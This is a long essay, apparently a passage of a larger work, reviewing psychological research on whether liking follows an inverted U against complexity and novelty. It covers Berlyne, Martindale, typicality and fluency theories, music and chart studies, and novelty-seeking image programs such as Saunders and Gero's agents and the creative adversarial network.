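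Records of the names parents chose support the inverted U more than ratings do. *From Karen to Katie*, a study of more than a century of first names, found that a name was more likely to catch on if names with similar sounds had been popular the year before, but that too much popularity put parents off. This suggests that people can reject overused things even if they say in surveys that they like familiar ones.

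### Martindale's tests of Berlyne

In 1990, Martindale, Kathleen Moore and Jonathan Borkum reported seven experiments on Berlyne's main predictions: the inverted U, the trade-off between different sources of arousal potential, and the dominance of collative properties such as complexity. The results gave little support to any of them. Liking mostly rose or fell steadily as each property increased. People who saw more of one property did not generally want less of another. Meaning and typicality (how good an example of its kind a thing is) predicted liking better than complexity did.

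A steady rise may simply mean that the experimenters never reached the peak. That explanation works less well for the missing trade-off, which should begin to show before the peak. On the illustrative curve used earlier, suppose a dull-coloured picture has 3 units of arousal potential and extra detail raises this to 3.8. Its hedonic value goes up by 0.16. If brighter colours had already put the picture at 3.8, the same detail would raise it to 4.6, still below the peak of 4.7, but would add only 0.07 to its hedonic value. The trade-off would be absent only towards the bottom of the curve, where the curve is still getting steeper.

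In two later experiments, Martindale and his colleagues also added stimulation from outside the thing people were judging. This seemed to affect liking by distracting people, not by adding to their arousal as Berlyne's theory predicts. Again, the relations were mostly steady and the trade-off was generally absent.

Marin and colleagues argue that such results don't justify abandoning Berlyne's theory. Even in studies that found no inverted U, people felt more aroused by works with stronger collative properties. On this reading, Berlyne was right about what arouses people, and the dispute is about how arousal affects pleasure.

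Brain recordings complicate that defence. In 1972, Nicki recorded the brain waves of 60 people as they looked at random checkerboards of low, medium and high complexity. The medium boards produced the strongest signs of arousal, and people in a companion experiment also chose to look at medium boards over the others. Liking could therefore follow an inverted U as complexity increases even if people always preferred more arousal, provided that very complex patterns arouse them less than moderately complex ones.

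Studies of buildings produced different results with different material. Imamoglu (2000) drew the fronts of traditional and modern Turkish houses, adding shutters, wooden lining and tiles to make them more complex, and 72 students liked the medium versions best. Heath and colleagues (2000) showed 60 students imaginary city skylines and found that liking rose with the complexity of the outline. Stamps (2002) used rows of seven houses that ranged from identical to completely different in size, shape and colour. Liking rose with variety or levelled off, but did not fall.

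Each of these researchers used "complexity" to mean something different: ornament, outline or variety. *Liking versus Complexity* reports that researchers who deliberately varied complexity have found rising, falling, U-shaped and inverted-U curves, possibly because each kind of complexity affects liking differently. Berlyne's theory requires all these kinds to contribute to a single total, arousal potential, but the evidence for such a total is weaker than the evidence for an inverted U in any particular experiment.

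### Why people might like typical things

According to the preference-for-prototypes theory, which Whitfield and Slatter proposed in 1979, people like things more the more typical they are of their kind. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In experiments published in 1988, Martindale and Moore found that people preferred more typical colours, and they proposed a mechanism for this preference.

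In their account, the mind holds knowledge in a network of connected units. Every chair a person sees strengthens the unit for chairs. A new chair activates that unit strongly if it resembles the chairs the person knows, and weakly if it is unusual, such as a chair made of antlers. Pleasure always grows with activation, so the theory predicts a steady rise and no peak. Meaningful things please because they activate many units at once. Complexity adds to pleasure when the added parts remind the viewer of something, but does little when they are just more corners on a shape. In *A dynamically minimalist cognitive explanation of musical preference*, Schubert, Hargreaves and North (2014) later explained the appeal of music in a similar way, by activation that spreads through a network of associations.

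Vogel, Ingendahl and Winkielman (2020), in *The Architecture of Prototype Preferences*, describe the preference as one for typical members of neutral categories. It would be odd if it extended to unpleasant categories, so that people liked a rubbish heap more for being typical. The theory also doesn't explain boredom, unless heavily used units become tired. Without that assumption, it predicts that the most typical pop song will be the most enjoyable, however many similar songs a listener has heard.

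Product designers face this problem because they want their work to look new. Wozniak (2012) summarises a 2003 study of consumer products by Hekkert, Snelders and van Wieringen. As a kind of product matures, its technical features become standard and manufacturers compete more on looks. Typical designs are seldom new, so each quality tends to hide the appeal of the other. People in the study liked both qualities, and preferred new designs that were still good examples of their kind.

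### Why ease might feel good

In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (2004), Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman proposed a broader explanation, that people like whatever they can process easily. Symmetrical shapes, strong contrasts, typical examples and familiar objects are all easy to process, so one mechanism could explain why people like them. Ease might feel good because it means that recognition is going well, or because familiar things are usually safe.

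Their most useful experiments made a picture easier to process without changing the picture. In one, people saw slightly blurred drawings of everyday objects. Just before each drawing, an outline flashed too briefly for anyone to notice. When the outline matched the drawing, people recognised the object faster and liked the drawing more. In another experiment, a word came before each picture. People gave the highest ratings to pictures that followed a matching word, such as a dog after "dog", lower ratings to those that followed a related word, such as a lock after "key", and the lowest ratings to those that followed an unrelated word, such as a desk after "snow".

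Recordings from facial muscles suggest that processing a picture easily produces a real but mild pleasure. Pictures that were easy to process increased activity in the muscle used for smiling within three seconds, before people gave any rating. They had no effect on the muscle used for frowning.

In a further experiment on how this pleasure affects people's judgements, Winkielman and Fazendeiro played background music and told some people that it might affect their feelings about the pictures. These people no longer preferred the pictures that followed related words, presumably because they thought the music caused the pleasant feeling. People who were told that the music might affect how easily things came to mind still preferred those pictures. People therefore seem to judge by the pleasant feeling rather than the ease itself.

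Reber and colleagues argue that ease of processing has its strongest effect when it comes as a surprise and the person doesn't know its source. On this account, a blank page gives little pleasure despite being easy to process, because the viewer expects that ease, while a complicated picture that suddenly makes sense can be very pleasing. They limit the theory to beauty in the sense of immediate pleasure, and most of the evidence concerns mild pleasures, such as those of a simple melody or an abstract shape. They accept that a modern work can have artistic value without being beautiful, so much of the high art that Martindale wanted to explain lies outside the theory.

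### Interest, confusion and very novel works

The psychologist Paul Silvia replaced arousal with appraisals, the often quick judgements people make about what they are facing. In his theory, people become interested only when they find something new, complex or unexpected and also feel able to understand it. If they feel unable to understand it, the same novelty confuses them.

The University of Glasgow's *Art Seeking Understanding*, an annotated bibliography, describes several of Silvia's tests. In one, 61 students rated 14 pieces of experimental visual art. When a work seemed complex, they found it interesting if it also seemed comprehensible and confusing if it didn't. But people may claim to understand whatever they enjoy, so Silvia gave 50 students two abstract poems and gave half of them a clue to the meaning of the second. Those with the clue found the second poem more interesting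 and less confusing than the first. Everyone read the same poems, so the second poem's complexity alone can't explain the difference.

Among 174 people who looked at mostly abstract works, the more someone knew about art, the more their interest depended on a work's novelty and the less on how easy it was to understand. This fits Martindale's view that an art changes faster when its makers work for one another. It also means a work can interest experts and merely confuse everyone else, a common complaint about modern art.

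The theories differ in what they predict when someone meets a very novel work and then gets to know it.

| Theory | First meeting | As the work becomes familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Berlyne's arousal theory | Displeasure, if the total arousal potential is well past the peak | Liking rises to a peak and then falls |
| Typicality theory | Little pleasure, because the work fits no known category well | Liking rises if the person forms a new category around such works |
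| Fluency theory | Little pleasure, because the work is hard to take in | Liking rises, but less once the person expects the work to be easy |
| Appraisal theory | Interest if the person feels able to understand it, confusion if not | Confusion may turn into interest, which fades as the novelty wears off |

A displeased first audience fits Berlyne's theory and does not clearly contradict typicality or fluency theory, so a riot at a premiere can't settle which is right. Reactions to later exposures are more informative, because only Berlyne's theory uses a fixed curve to predict both a rise and a fall in pleasure, though the other two could account for a fall if boredom were added as a separate process. In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) found that liking only rose over 28 hearings.

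Fluency theory has the most trouble explaining why people enjoy difficult art. The University of Glasgow bibliography reports an experiment by Muth, Hesslinger and Carbon (2015) in which 39 people rated 17 ambiguous artworks from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. People liked a work more when they found it more ambiguous and when it gave them stronger insights. Whether they thought the ambiguity could be resolved made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment by Muth and Carbon, 30 people looked repeatedly at patchy pictures, some of which contained a hidden face. Liking rose briefly when someone suddenly saw the face, but did not rise with repetition alone. People seem to get a pleasure from finding order that they don't get when a picture is easy to process from the start.

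Graf and Landwehr (2015), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Fluency-Based Aesthetics*, tried to repair the theory by dividing the response into two stages. The first is automatic and produces pleasure or displeasure, depending on how easy the work is to process. A person who wants more then makes a deliberate effort to understand the work, and the success or failure of that effort produces interest, boredom or confusion. A difficult work can therefore be unpleasant at first and rewarding later. The second stage also makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher has to know how much effort each viewer was willing to make.

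Silvia's theory better explains how people respond to difficult art, but it predicts interest, and people can find a work interesting without liking it. It also doesn't predict which works a given viewer will feel able to understand, so a composer would still have to play a piece to someone to find out.

### What remains of the escalation argument

Martindale published *The Clockwork Muse* in the same year as the seven experiments. The book explains the history of art by a preference for medium arousal potential, which the experiments failed to find. This conflict damages some parts of his historical theory much more than others.

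In the habituation model described earlier, each artist raises the arousal potential of a work just enough to bring the audience back to the peak of the curve, so the model fails if there is no peak. If people always preferred more stimulation, the first ambitious artist would make the most stimulating work possible, and later artists could not exceed it. If people cared only about typicality, artists would do best to copy existing work, and art would never change.

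Habituation can explain why art changes without an inverted U. If people tire of typical works, a slightly unusual one may please them more. A demand for originality can also explain it, because artists who believe that copies don't count must make something different, however much the public enjoys copies. This demand is probably a safer premise than habituation, since repetition often raises liking in experiments. But it is cultural rather than neural, and the Chinese painters who took pride in copying didn't share it.

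The inverted U also explained why artists move in small steps: a work much more novel than its predecessors would be unpleasant. A liking for typicality can do this job instead. Let s be the distance between a new work and the current norm. Suppose that novelty adds n·s to people's liking, and that the loss of typicality subtracts c·s²:

liking = n·s − c·s²

Liking is then greatest when s = n/(2c). If n is 1 and c is 0.5, the best-liked new work lies one unit from the norm. Once the audience accepts it as the new norm, the next artist moves one unit further. Each move is limited only because the loss grows faster than the gain. If both grew in proportion to distance, artists would either stay where they were or go as far as they could. The experiments on consumer products show that people value both qualities, but not that the loss grows faster than the gain.

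A graph of this formula is also an inverted U, but its horizontal axis is distance from the norm, and a work can differ from the norm by being quieter or plainer than usual. If each artist picks a direction at random, many steps cancel out and the art drifts. It escalates only if most steps raise arousal potential. If, as Martindale claims, the high arts retain a memory of their past, artists cannot go back, but a painter can avoid the past by changing the subject or the materials without making the picture more arousing.

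Peak shift could give artistic change a direction, because it would push artists to exaggerate whatever sets admired works apart. For nineteenth-century poets this seems to have meant using darker and more concrete words, though in another period it could mean restraint.

The lack of trade-offs between sources of arousal is a bigger problem for Martindale's explanations of particular arts. His accounts of women's fashion and of painters of nudes assume that one source can make up for another, but his own experiments generally found no such substitution. If outside stimulation merely distracts people, his reason for expecting a war to make them want calmer art also fails.

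Martindale could accept that meaning matters more than complexity, since he had argued only that meaning can't keep increasing. But if complexity and novelty have little effect on liking, artists gain little by adding them, and the pressure to escalate is weak. A push of a tenth of a unit per generation would take 100 generations, or about 2,000 years, to match the typical combined effect of the random shocks in the earlier example. Martindale's index for British poetry rose much too steadily over 460 years for such a weak push to explain it. Either poets valued novelty far more than the people in his experiments did, or the rise had another cause.

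## Measuring the curve again, 2010 to 2026

By 2010, researchers had found that liking could rise with complexity, fall with it, or peak or dip at middle levels. Since then they have tried to explain the disagreement by measuring complexity with computers, looking at individuals as well as averages, and comparing different ways of asking about liking. They still find the inverted U, but as one of several patterns.

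### Why earlier results conflicted

Researchers had used the word "complexity" for different things. Van Geert and Wagemans (2018), in *Order, Complexity, and Aesthetic Appreciation*, describe how Nadal and colleagues separated three of them in 2010. People liked pictures better when they contained more elements and more varied ones. When the elements were less organised, liking mostly fell or followed a U. Only asymmetry produced an inverted U. The evidence for these patterns is preliminary, but if they hold, people may like a crowded street for its variety and dislike a scattered heap of bricks for its disorder, although both are complex.

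Berlyne's theory adds all such properties into one total, so a person who enjoys one kind of complexity should tend to enjoy the others. But Rump found in 1968 that people's preferences for different kinds did not correlate. Van Geert and Wagemans now use "complexity" only for the quantity and variety of information in a picture, and "order" for how that information is organised.

Another problem was that narrow ranges of stimuli may cover only one side of a peak. Covering both sides can require very strange material. North and Hargreaves found an inverted U for new age music in 1995, but North, Krause and colleagues conceded in *Energy, Typicality, and Music Sales* (2017) that some of those pieces were so repetitive or intricate that most people would hardly think of them as music. The curve may distinguish such pieces from ordinary songs without predicting which of two ordinary songs people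 will prefer.

Marin and Leder (2013) add in *Examining Complexity across Domains* that several of the earlier studies used few people and few stimuli. Many of the stimuli were also artificial, and researchers often avoided emotional ones.

### Complexity by computer

Most early researchers asked people to rate complexity, but familiarity affects the ratings. Forsythe, Street and Helmy (2016), in *Revisiting Rossion and Pourtois with new ratings*, cite an experiment in which people who had become familiar with nonsense shapes rated them as less complex than they really were. A graph of liking against rated complexity may therefore partly reflect familiarity. Researchers can avoid this problem by using computers to measure the picture or sound itself.

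| Measure | What the computer calculates |
|---|---|
| Compressed file size | How much storage a picture or recording needs after a program has removed its repetitions |
| Edge density | How much of a picture consists of sharp changes in brightness |
| Entropy | How unpredictable the brightness values, notes or chords are on average |
| Surprise | How improbable each note or chord is, given what came before |

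Compression works as a measure of complexity because a program can store a clear sky as an instruction to repeat one colour, but needs far more information for a hedge. Forsythe and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between file size and people's ratings of 260 line drawings of everyday things. The best measure depends on the material. Marin and Leder found that file size and contrast matched people's ratings best for photographs of everyday scenes, whereas for paintings only one method of detecting edges did as well. File size can also mislead, because random static hardly compresses at all, though a viewer may see only grey fuzz.

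To measure surprise in music, researchers often use a program that learns from a collection of tunes how likely each note is to follow the notes before it. For *Relationships Between Surprise, Liking, and Error Perception in Musical Listening*, Korkor, Noreika and colleagues (2025) trained such a program on 903 melodies, including German and Nova Scotian folk songs and Bach chorales. A note's surprise in bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the program gives it. Three successive notes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/32 have surprises of 1, 2 and 5 bits, for a total of 8. A program trained on Indian ragas would give the same melody a different total, because the probabilities depend on the training tunes.

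Yanagisawa (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Free Energy as Emotion Potential*, used surprise to restate Berlyne's theory. When people see something, they work out what it is, and this changes their beliefs. The total surprise of what they see then has two parts:

−log p(x) = KL(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before) + average of −log p(x | cause)

Here x is what the viewer sees, and the cause is what the viewer takes x to be. The first part measures how far x changes the viewer's beliefs, and Yanagisawa identifies it with novelty. The second measures how hard x is to predict even when the viewer knows the cause, and Yanagisawa identifies it with complexity.

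Suppose a viewer gives a 1/4 probability that the next picture will show a moth and, if it does, a 1/8 probability that the moth will have a particular outline, which no other animal has. If that outline appears, learning that the picture shows a moth carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits of novelty, and the outline carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of complexity. The total is 5 bits, which matches the outline's overall probability of 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32. Novelty and complexity can thus be measured in a common unit, which Berlyne lacked, although loudness and meaning still can't be measured in it.

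The formula doesn't specify how pleasure depends on the total. Yanagisawa assumed a Wundt curve and tested it by asking 20 students to rate 48 butterfly outlines for novelty, complexity and beauty. Yanagisawa then added the average ratings of novelty and complexity. A straight line fitted to this sum explained 0.4 per cent of the variation in beauty, while a curve explained 58 per cent. The curve's equation puts the peak at about 3.7, but a bell-shaped curve fitted to the same data peaks at around 5. The test relied on the students' ratings, so it did not check whether surprise measured in bits predicts beauty.

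### What counts as a hump

Yanagisawa used the most common test for an inverted U, which is to fit the equation

liking = a + bx + cx²

where x is complexity. If c is reliably negative, the fitted curve bends downwards, and many researchers take this as evidence of an inverted U. But liking that rises quickly and then levels off also gives a negative c. In this invented example, liking never falls:

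| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual liking | 0.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.75 | 7.88 |
| Best-fitting curve | 0.5 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |

The fitted curve peaks at a complexity of about 5.7 and then drops, because an equation with a squared term can't level off. The peak also lies within the range of the data, which some researchers use as an extra check.

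A better test divides the stimuli at the supposed peak and fits a separate straight line to each side. The left line must reliably rise and the right line must reliably fall. In the example, liking still rises between levels 6 and 7, so the test correctly finds no hump. Researchers should fix the rule for choosing the dividing point in advance, because if they try many points, one may show opposite slopes by chance. They also need plenty of stimuli beyond the peak. In Wohlwill's 1968 experiment, the fall in liking for paintings depended on a single picture.

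In the first of Korkor and colleagues' three experiments, a curve with a squared term fitted people's liking for melodies better than a straight line did, and explained 61 per cent of the variation. But the curve was not an inverted U, because people liked the most predictable melodies best and the least predictable ones least.

### Groups hidden in an average

Even a hump that passes the two-line test may not describe anyone's taste. Suppose half of an audience prefers complex pictures and the other half prefers simple ones, with these invented ratings:

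| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer complex pictures | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |
| People who prefer simple pictures | 7 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.75 | 6 | 5.75 | 4.5 |

Nobody likes level 3 best, but the average peaks there because each half of the audience strongly dislikes one extreme and is fairly content with everything else.

In their 2016 paper *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk and colleagues looked for such groups. They showed 30 people 144 computer-generated grey images, each a square filled with circles, hexagons, squares or triangles of decreasing size. People saw each image for one second and rated how much they liked it, and later rated its complexity. Average liking formed an inverted U when plotted against complexity.

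The researchers then used a program to group people by the similarity of their ratings, and two groups described the data better than any larger number. Twenty people liked images less as complexity increased, with a correlation of −0.79 between the group's average liking and complexity. The other ten liked them more, with a correlation of 0.87. Both groups gave the images similar complexity ratings, so they differed in taste rather than in how complex they found the images. Those who preferred complex images also took slightly longer to decide how much they liked each one (1.80 seconds versus 1.64).

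A statistical model with a separate straight line for each group fitted the ratings much better than a single inverted-U curve for everyone. The comparison favours the groups because the researchers had formed them from the same liking ratings they used to test the model. They also never compared two groups with one, since the program tried only two to eight groups. A fairer test would sort people by their ratings of half the images and then predict their ratings of the other half.

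Two straight lines also can't explain the hump, because the average of straight lines is always a straight line. At least some people's liking must have curved, as it does in the table above. The study gives good evidence that people's tastes run in opposite directions, but it doesn't rule out peaks in individual people's liking. Research on fractals, patterns that repeat at smaller and smaller scales, has found both. Fractal dimension measures how intricate a pattern is, from 1 to 2 for flat images, and Van Geert and Wagemans report that people on average prefer about 1.3 to 1.5. But liking peaks in the middle for some groups, only rises with fractal dimension for others and only falls for the rest.

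If the public is divided, artists in Martindale's theory have no single peak to aim for. A painter who aims for the average preferred complexity may please fewer people than two painters, one making very plain work and the other very intricate work. If both groups become bored, one may want more complexity and the other a different kind of plainness.

### Beauty, pleasantness and liking

Researchers have asked people how beautiful things are, how pleasant they are and how much they like them, and have often treated the answers as interchangeable. Marin and colleagues tested whether they are by putting each question to a different group of people. In their first experiment, 206 women looked at photographs of everyday scenes, cartoon versions of the photographs, or paintings that mostly dated from the nineteenth century. There were 96 pictures of each kind, and each woman saw only one kind.

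Once the researchers had allowed for familiarity, complexity did not reliably correlate with any of the answers for photographs or cartoons. The more complex paintings seemed more beautiful (a correlation of 0.26). They also seemed slightly less pleasant (−0.16), though that figure could be due to chance, and liking had almost no correlation with complexity. The answers about beauty and pleasantness differed more for arousal. Women found the more arousing paintings much less pleasant (−0.56) but hardly less beautiful (−0.07).

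In the second experiment, 77 women with little or no musical training heard 92 excerpts of nineteenth-century piano music, each 15 seconds long. More complex excerpts were more arousing, with correlations of about 0.85, as Berlyne would have expected. But only beauty followed an inverted U. Pleasantness fell with complexity, while liking rose, but only after the researchers allowed for familiarity.

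The inverted U for beauty is shallow. The fitted curve peaks at 4.4 on the seven-point complexity scale, very close to the excerpts' average complexity. An excerpt one standard deviation simpler or more complex than the peak is rated only 0.14 of a point lower on the seven-point beauty scale, and the curve explains 11 per cent of the variation. The researchers relied on the squared term and did not test the two sides of the curve separately. Familiarity was more clearly related to beauty, with a correlation of 0.53.

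A different group of women answered each of the three questions, so differences between the groups could explain some of the contrast, but they are unlikely to explain much of it because the groups' complexity ratings for the music agreed almost perfectly. Martindale's claim that pleasure selects works therefore needs to distinguish liking from pleasantness. A public that chose the music it liked would push this kind of music towards complexity, while one that chose the music it found pleasant would push it towards simplicity.

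### Surprise and uncertainty in music

Listeners' response to a surprising chord also depends on how uncertain they were about what would come next. Entropy measures this uncertainty before the chord arrives, and a chord can be equally surprising whether entropy is high or low.

| Context | Entropy | Surprise of the likeliest chord | Surprise of any other chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chord has a probability of 0.9, and two others have 0.05 each | 0.57 bits | 0.15 bits | 4.3 bits |
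| One chord has a probability of 0.3, and fourteen others have 0.05 each | 3.5 bits | 1.7 bits | 4.3 bits |

An unlikely chord carries 4.3 bits of surprise in both contexts, but the listener firmly expected a different chord only in the first. If liking depended on surprise alone, listeners would enjoy the chord equally in both.

For *Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure* (2019), Cheung and colleagues used a computer model to analyse 80,000 chords from 745 American hits (Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences, *The Science of a Billboard Hit Song*, 2019). Listeners most enjoyed surprising chords when they had been fairly sure what was coming, and unsurprising chords when they had been unsure (paper's highlights in Neuroscience News, *Enjoyment of pop music classics linked to combination of uncertainty and surprise*).

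Gold and colleagues reached a similar result with melodies in the same year. Korkor and colleagues report that listeners in that study preferred melodies of intermediate unpredictability. However, they preferred more predictable notes when a melody was uncertain and less predictable notes when it was more certain. A later brain-imaging study, *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, again found that the complexity of listeners' expectations affected their liking. It also found that uncertainty and surprise together affected activity in the striatum, a brain region involved in reward.

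These results resemble the trade-off between sources of arousal that Berlyne predicted and Martindale's experiments generally failed to find. If uncertainty and surprise both add to arousal, a listener who already has plenty of one should want less of the other. Cheung (2023) describes a theory that offers a different explanation, based on learning. In this theory, the brain gives more weight to an error when its prediction was confident, and the weighted error rewards the listener for continuing to learn. A surprise in a clear context would then be pleasing because it is informative, and total arousal need not matter.

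Korkor and colleagues expected to find an inverted U but did not. They took short melodies and made 20 versions of each by changing the pitch of a single note, from the most predictable choice to very improbable ones. In the first experiment, 182 people heard the original melodies several times before rating the versions. Liking fell as the note became less predictable. The researchers wondered whether people just preferred the tunes they had learned, so they made half the melodies in the second experiment new to the listeners, but liking fell as it had before.

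The third experiment used phrases from the jazz saxophonist Charlie Parker, because jazz listeners might expect surprises. Participants did tolerate more surprise in these phrases. On average, a note had an even chance of sounding like a mistake at a surprise of 10.1, compared with 8.6 in the classical melodies of the second experiment. But participants still liked the predictable versions best.

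Of these music experiments, this is the largest recent one that failed to find the curve, but its design may have encouraged people to dislike surprises. The instructions warned that melodies might contain errors, and listeners rated their liking on the same page on which they reported surprise and errors. One odd note in a simple tune can also sound like a playing mistake, whereas a composer who wants a richer piece changes the harmony and rhythm around it. The experiments show that improbability alone doesn't make music more enjoyable, but they leave open whether people like moderately unpredictable music that makes sense as a whole.

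### Songs in the charts

North and colleagues tested Berlyne's theory outside the laboratory on 143,353 recordings, all the music for which they had British sales data. They trained a program to measure how energetic music sounds, using 100 calm and 100 energetic examples. They then compared each recording's energy with its success in the British and American charts.

Calm and energetic recordings did better than moderate ones, so the graph formed an upright U, the opposite of Berlyne's prediction. The printed formula for chart success divides by a chart's importance, so a number one on the Scottish albums chart scores eight times as much as a number one on the main singles chart. This may be a misprint, but the U also appeared when the researchers simply counted weeks in the charts.

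North and colleagues suggest that commercial recordings cover too narrow a range to include the extremes that people dislike. They also argue that people choose music for a purpose. In an earlier experiment, people on exercise bikes chose arousing music and people who were relaxing chose calm music, although Berlyne's theory implies that both groups should have wanted to moderate their arousal. Combining the data from these occasions would produce two peaks with a dip between them, much as combining data from people with opposite tastes can produce a hump.

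In pop music, chart success followed an inverted U, with moderately typical songs reaching higher positions than very typical or very unusual ones. This fits the idea that a hit should differ a little from its rivals. But the sample of songs was so large that even a tiny effect could be statistically significant. The published figures imply that typicality explains about 0.07 per cent of the variation in chart success in one analysis and 0.14 per cent in the other, so it is almost useless for predicting how well a particular song will do.

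Classical music gave Berlyne more support. North and colleagues cite a 1980 study in which Simonton measured how improbable the first six notes were in 15,618 classical themes. Plotted against improbability, popularity formed an inverted J, a hump with one side shorter than the other.

### How often the inverted U appears

The best count comes from music, where Chmiel and Schubert reviewed 57 studies in 2017 that compared liking with either complexity or familiarity. Korkor and colleagues report that 15 of these, about a quarter, strongly supported the full inverted U. Another 35 found a steady rise or fall that could be one half of the curve, and the remaining seven fitted neither description.

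The 35 steady results only weakly support Berlyne. Theories based on mere exposure, typicality or processing fluency also predict steady changes, and a rise counts as half of an inverted U only if liking would have fallen if the researchers had tested a wider range. Results for pictures are just as mixed. Besides the inverted U for drawings of Turkish houses, Van Geert and Wagemans list studies in which liking rose steadily for snowflakes and dipped in the middle for solid objects.

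A full inverted U is most plausible when the stimuli range from very plain to almost incomprehensible, when people dislike both extremes of the quality being varied, and when researchers average the answers of people with different tastes. The curve is least useful for predicting choices among works that already have an audience.

Chmiel and Schubert's count includes familiarity because repeated exposure should move a listener along the curve. Forsythe and colleagues cite Moreland and Topolinski's review, which concluded that liking first rises with exposure and later falls. One proposed reason, which doesn't involve arousal, is that people may put part of their liking down to familiarity and discount it, which they can do only if they notice that they have seen something many times.

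Recent experiments have also found that repeated exposure sometimes has little effect on liking. When Korkor and colleagues played jazz phrases three times in a row, listeners' surprise fell with each hearing but their liking did not change. If surprise were the main source of pleasure or displeasure, liking should have changed too, unless three hearings were too few or the listeners were near the flat top of the curve.

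What people do during each exposure may matter more than the number of exposures. Belke, Leder and Carbon (2015), in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, found that people without artistic expertise came to prefer challenging portraits after evaluating them repeatedly, but not after merely seeing them repeatedly. Belke and colleagues think that people enjoy such pictures more as they work out the pictures' meaning.

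This makes it harder to predict when an audience will force artists to make stronger work. An audience that keeps thinking about difficult art may like it more for a time instead of tiring of it, and so give artists less reason to escalate.

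## Programs that seek novelty by Wundt's curve, 2001 to 2026

While psychologists argued about the inverted U, some computer scientists built it into image-making programs, assuming in advance that moderate novelty is best. These programs can therefore show what would follow if Berlyne and Martindale were right about audiences, but not that people's approval would lead a generator to the same result. Any evidence about people comes from ratings that some of the designers collected afterwards.

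### A society of image-making agents

In *The Digital Clockwork Muse* (2001), whose title echoes Martindale's book, Rob Saunders and John Gero described a society of agents, small programs that make images, judge them and send interesting ones to each other. Motz (2025), in *Modeling social creativity with large-scale multi-agent systems*, a bachelor's thesis that Saunders supervised at Leiden, sets out the original algorithm. Each agent has a current image and a memory of images it has met. In every round it does the following:

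1. It recalculates its interest in its current image, given what is now in its memory.
2. It scores the images that other agents have sent, adds them to its memory and reports the scores to the senders. It puts high-scoring images in a public collection, and adopts any that beats its current image.
3. It makes a new image from its current one and scores it. If the score is high enough, it sends the image to another agent. It keeps whichever of its two images scores higher.
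4. It updates a running average of its interest. If the average drops too low, the agent counts as bored and tries an image from the public collection.

An image enters the collection only if an agent other than its maker adds it. Agents habituate because they remember the images they meet, which makes similar images less novel to them.

To turn novelty into interest, each agent subtracts a punishment curve from a reward curve, as in Berlyne's theory. Motz's version measures novelty from 0 to 1 and gives most agents the formula

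interest = F((x − p + 0.2) / 0.15) − 1.2 × F((x − p − 0.2) / 0.15)

Here x is the novelty of the image, p is the agent's preferred novelty and F is the S-shaped cumulative curve of the normal distribution. The formula gives these values for three agents:

| Novelty of the image | Agent preferring 0.3 | Agent preferring 0.5 | Agent preferring 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
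| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | −0.09 | 0.40 |

An image that is ideal for the first agent barely interests the third, and the third agent's ideal image slightly repels the first. Agents with different preferences should therefore exchange few images. *Novelty-Seeking Multi-Agent Systems* (Linkola, Takala and Toivonen, 2016) reports that Saunders and Gero did find that cliques emerged. Motz adds that these early societies had fewer than twenty agents and formed cliques only under artificial constraints.

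Motz ran societies of 20 to 500 agents to see whether cliques would form without such help. To pass the test, modularity, which measures how far links stay within groups, had to remain above 0.3 for at least 1,000 steps. It peaked at 0.35 to 0.37 within the first 100 steps, but fell below 0.1 by about step 2,000. Modularity was lowest when all the agents had the same preference, so differences in taste had some effect but did not produce lasting groups. However, the agents chose recipients at random and could not learn to send their work to those who liked it. Human artists can choose their audience, as Martindale's poets did when they wrote for one another.

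Habituation makes the agents' images almost certain to drift, but nothing in the scoring favours complexity, so the images need not become more complex. Motz did not measure complexity over time. The agents built their images from nested mathematical operations, with more layers generally giving more intricate patterns, and Motz limited how complex the images could become by keeping the nesting between 6 and 10 layers.

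Novelty could have escalated without showing up in the agents' scores. Motz rescaled novelty against the latest 10,000 scores, so that a score near the lowest of them counted as 0 and one near the highest as 1. If every new image became twice as different from earlier ones, the rescaled scores would eventually look the same as before. Average interest settled between 0.12 and 0.17, well below the possible 0.80, but this could have happened whether novelty was escalating or the images were changing aimlessly.

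### Recognisably art, but in no known style

In *CAN*, Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) applied Martindale's theory to painting. They wanted a generator that would raise arousal potential without triggering aversion, following his principle that artists raise it only enough to offset habituation.

They started from the generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of programs that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real ones. As both improve, the generator's images come to resemble the training set. A GAN that learns perfectly from paintings therefore produces more of what painters have already done.

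In the team's creative adversarial network (CAN), the discriminator also learns to recognise styles, using 75,753 paintings in 25 styles, such as Baroque, Cubism and Pop Art. It sends the generator two signals: how much an image looks like real art, and how easily it fits a known style. The generator tries to minimise

log(1 − a) − Σ [(1/K) log pₖ + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − pₖ)]

Here a is the probability the discriminator gives to the image being real art, K is the number of styles, pₖ is the probability of style k, and the sum runs over all the styles. The first part falls as the image looks more like art. The second is a penalty for having a clear style, which is smallest when every style is equally likely. With 25 styles, its minimum is about 4.2. The penalty rises to 7.6 if the discriminator gives one style a probability of 90 per cent and divides the remaining probability evenly among the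 others, and to 11.9 if it gives that style 99 per cent.

The best image under this formula looks like art but could belong to any style. The formula does not contain a Wundt curve, because more ambiguity always lowers the penalty. Only the requirement to look like art limits the generator, and the balance between that requirement and ambiguity replaces the curve's peak. That balance depends on how the designers weighted the two parts and on what the discriminator has learned, not on what viewers find unpleasant.

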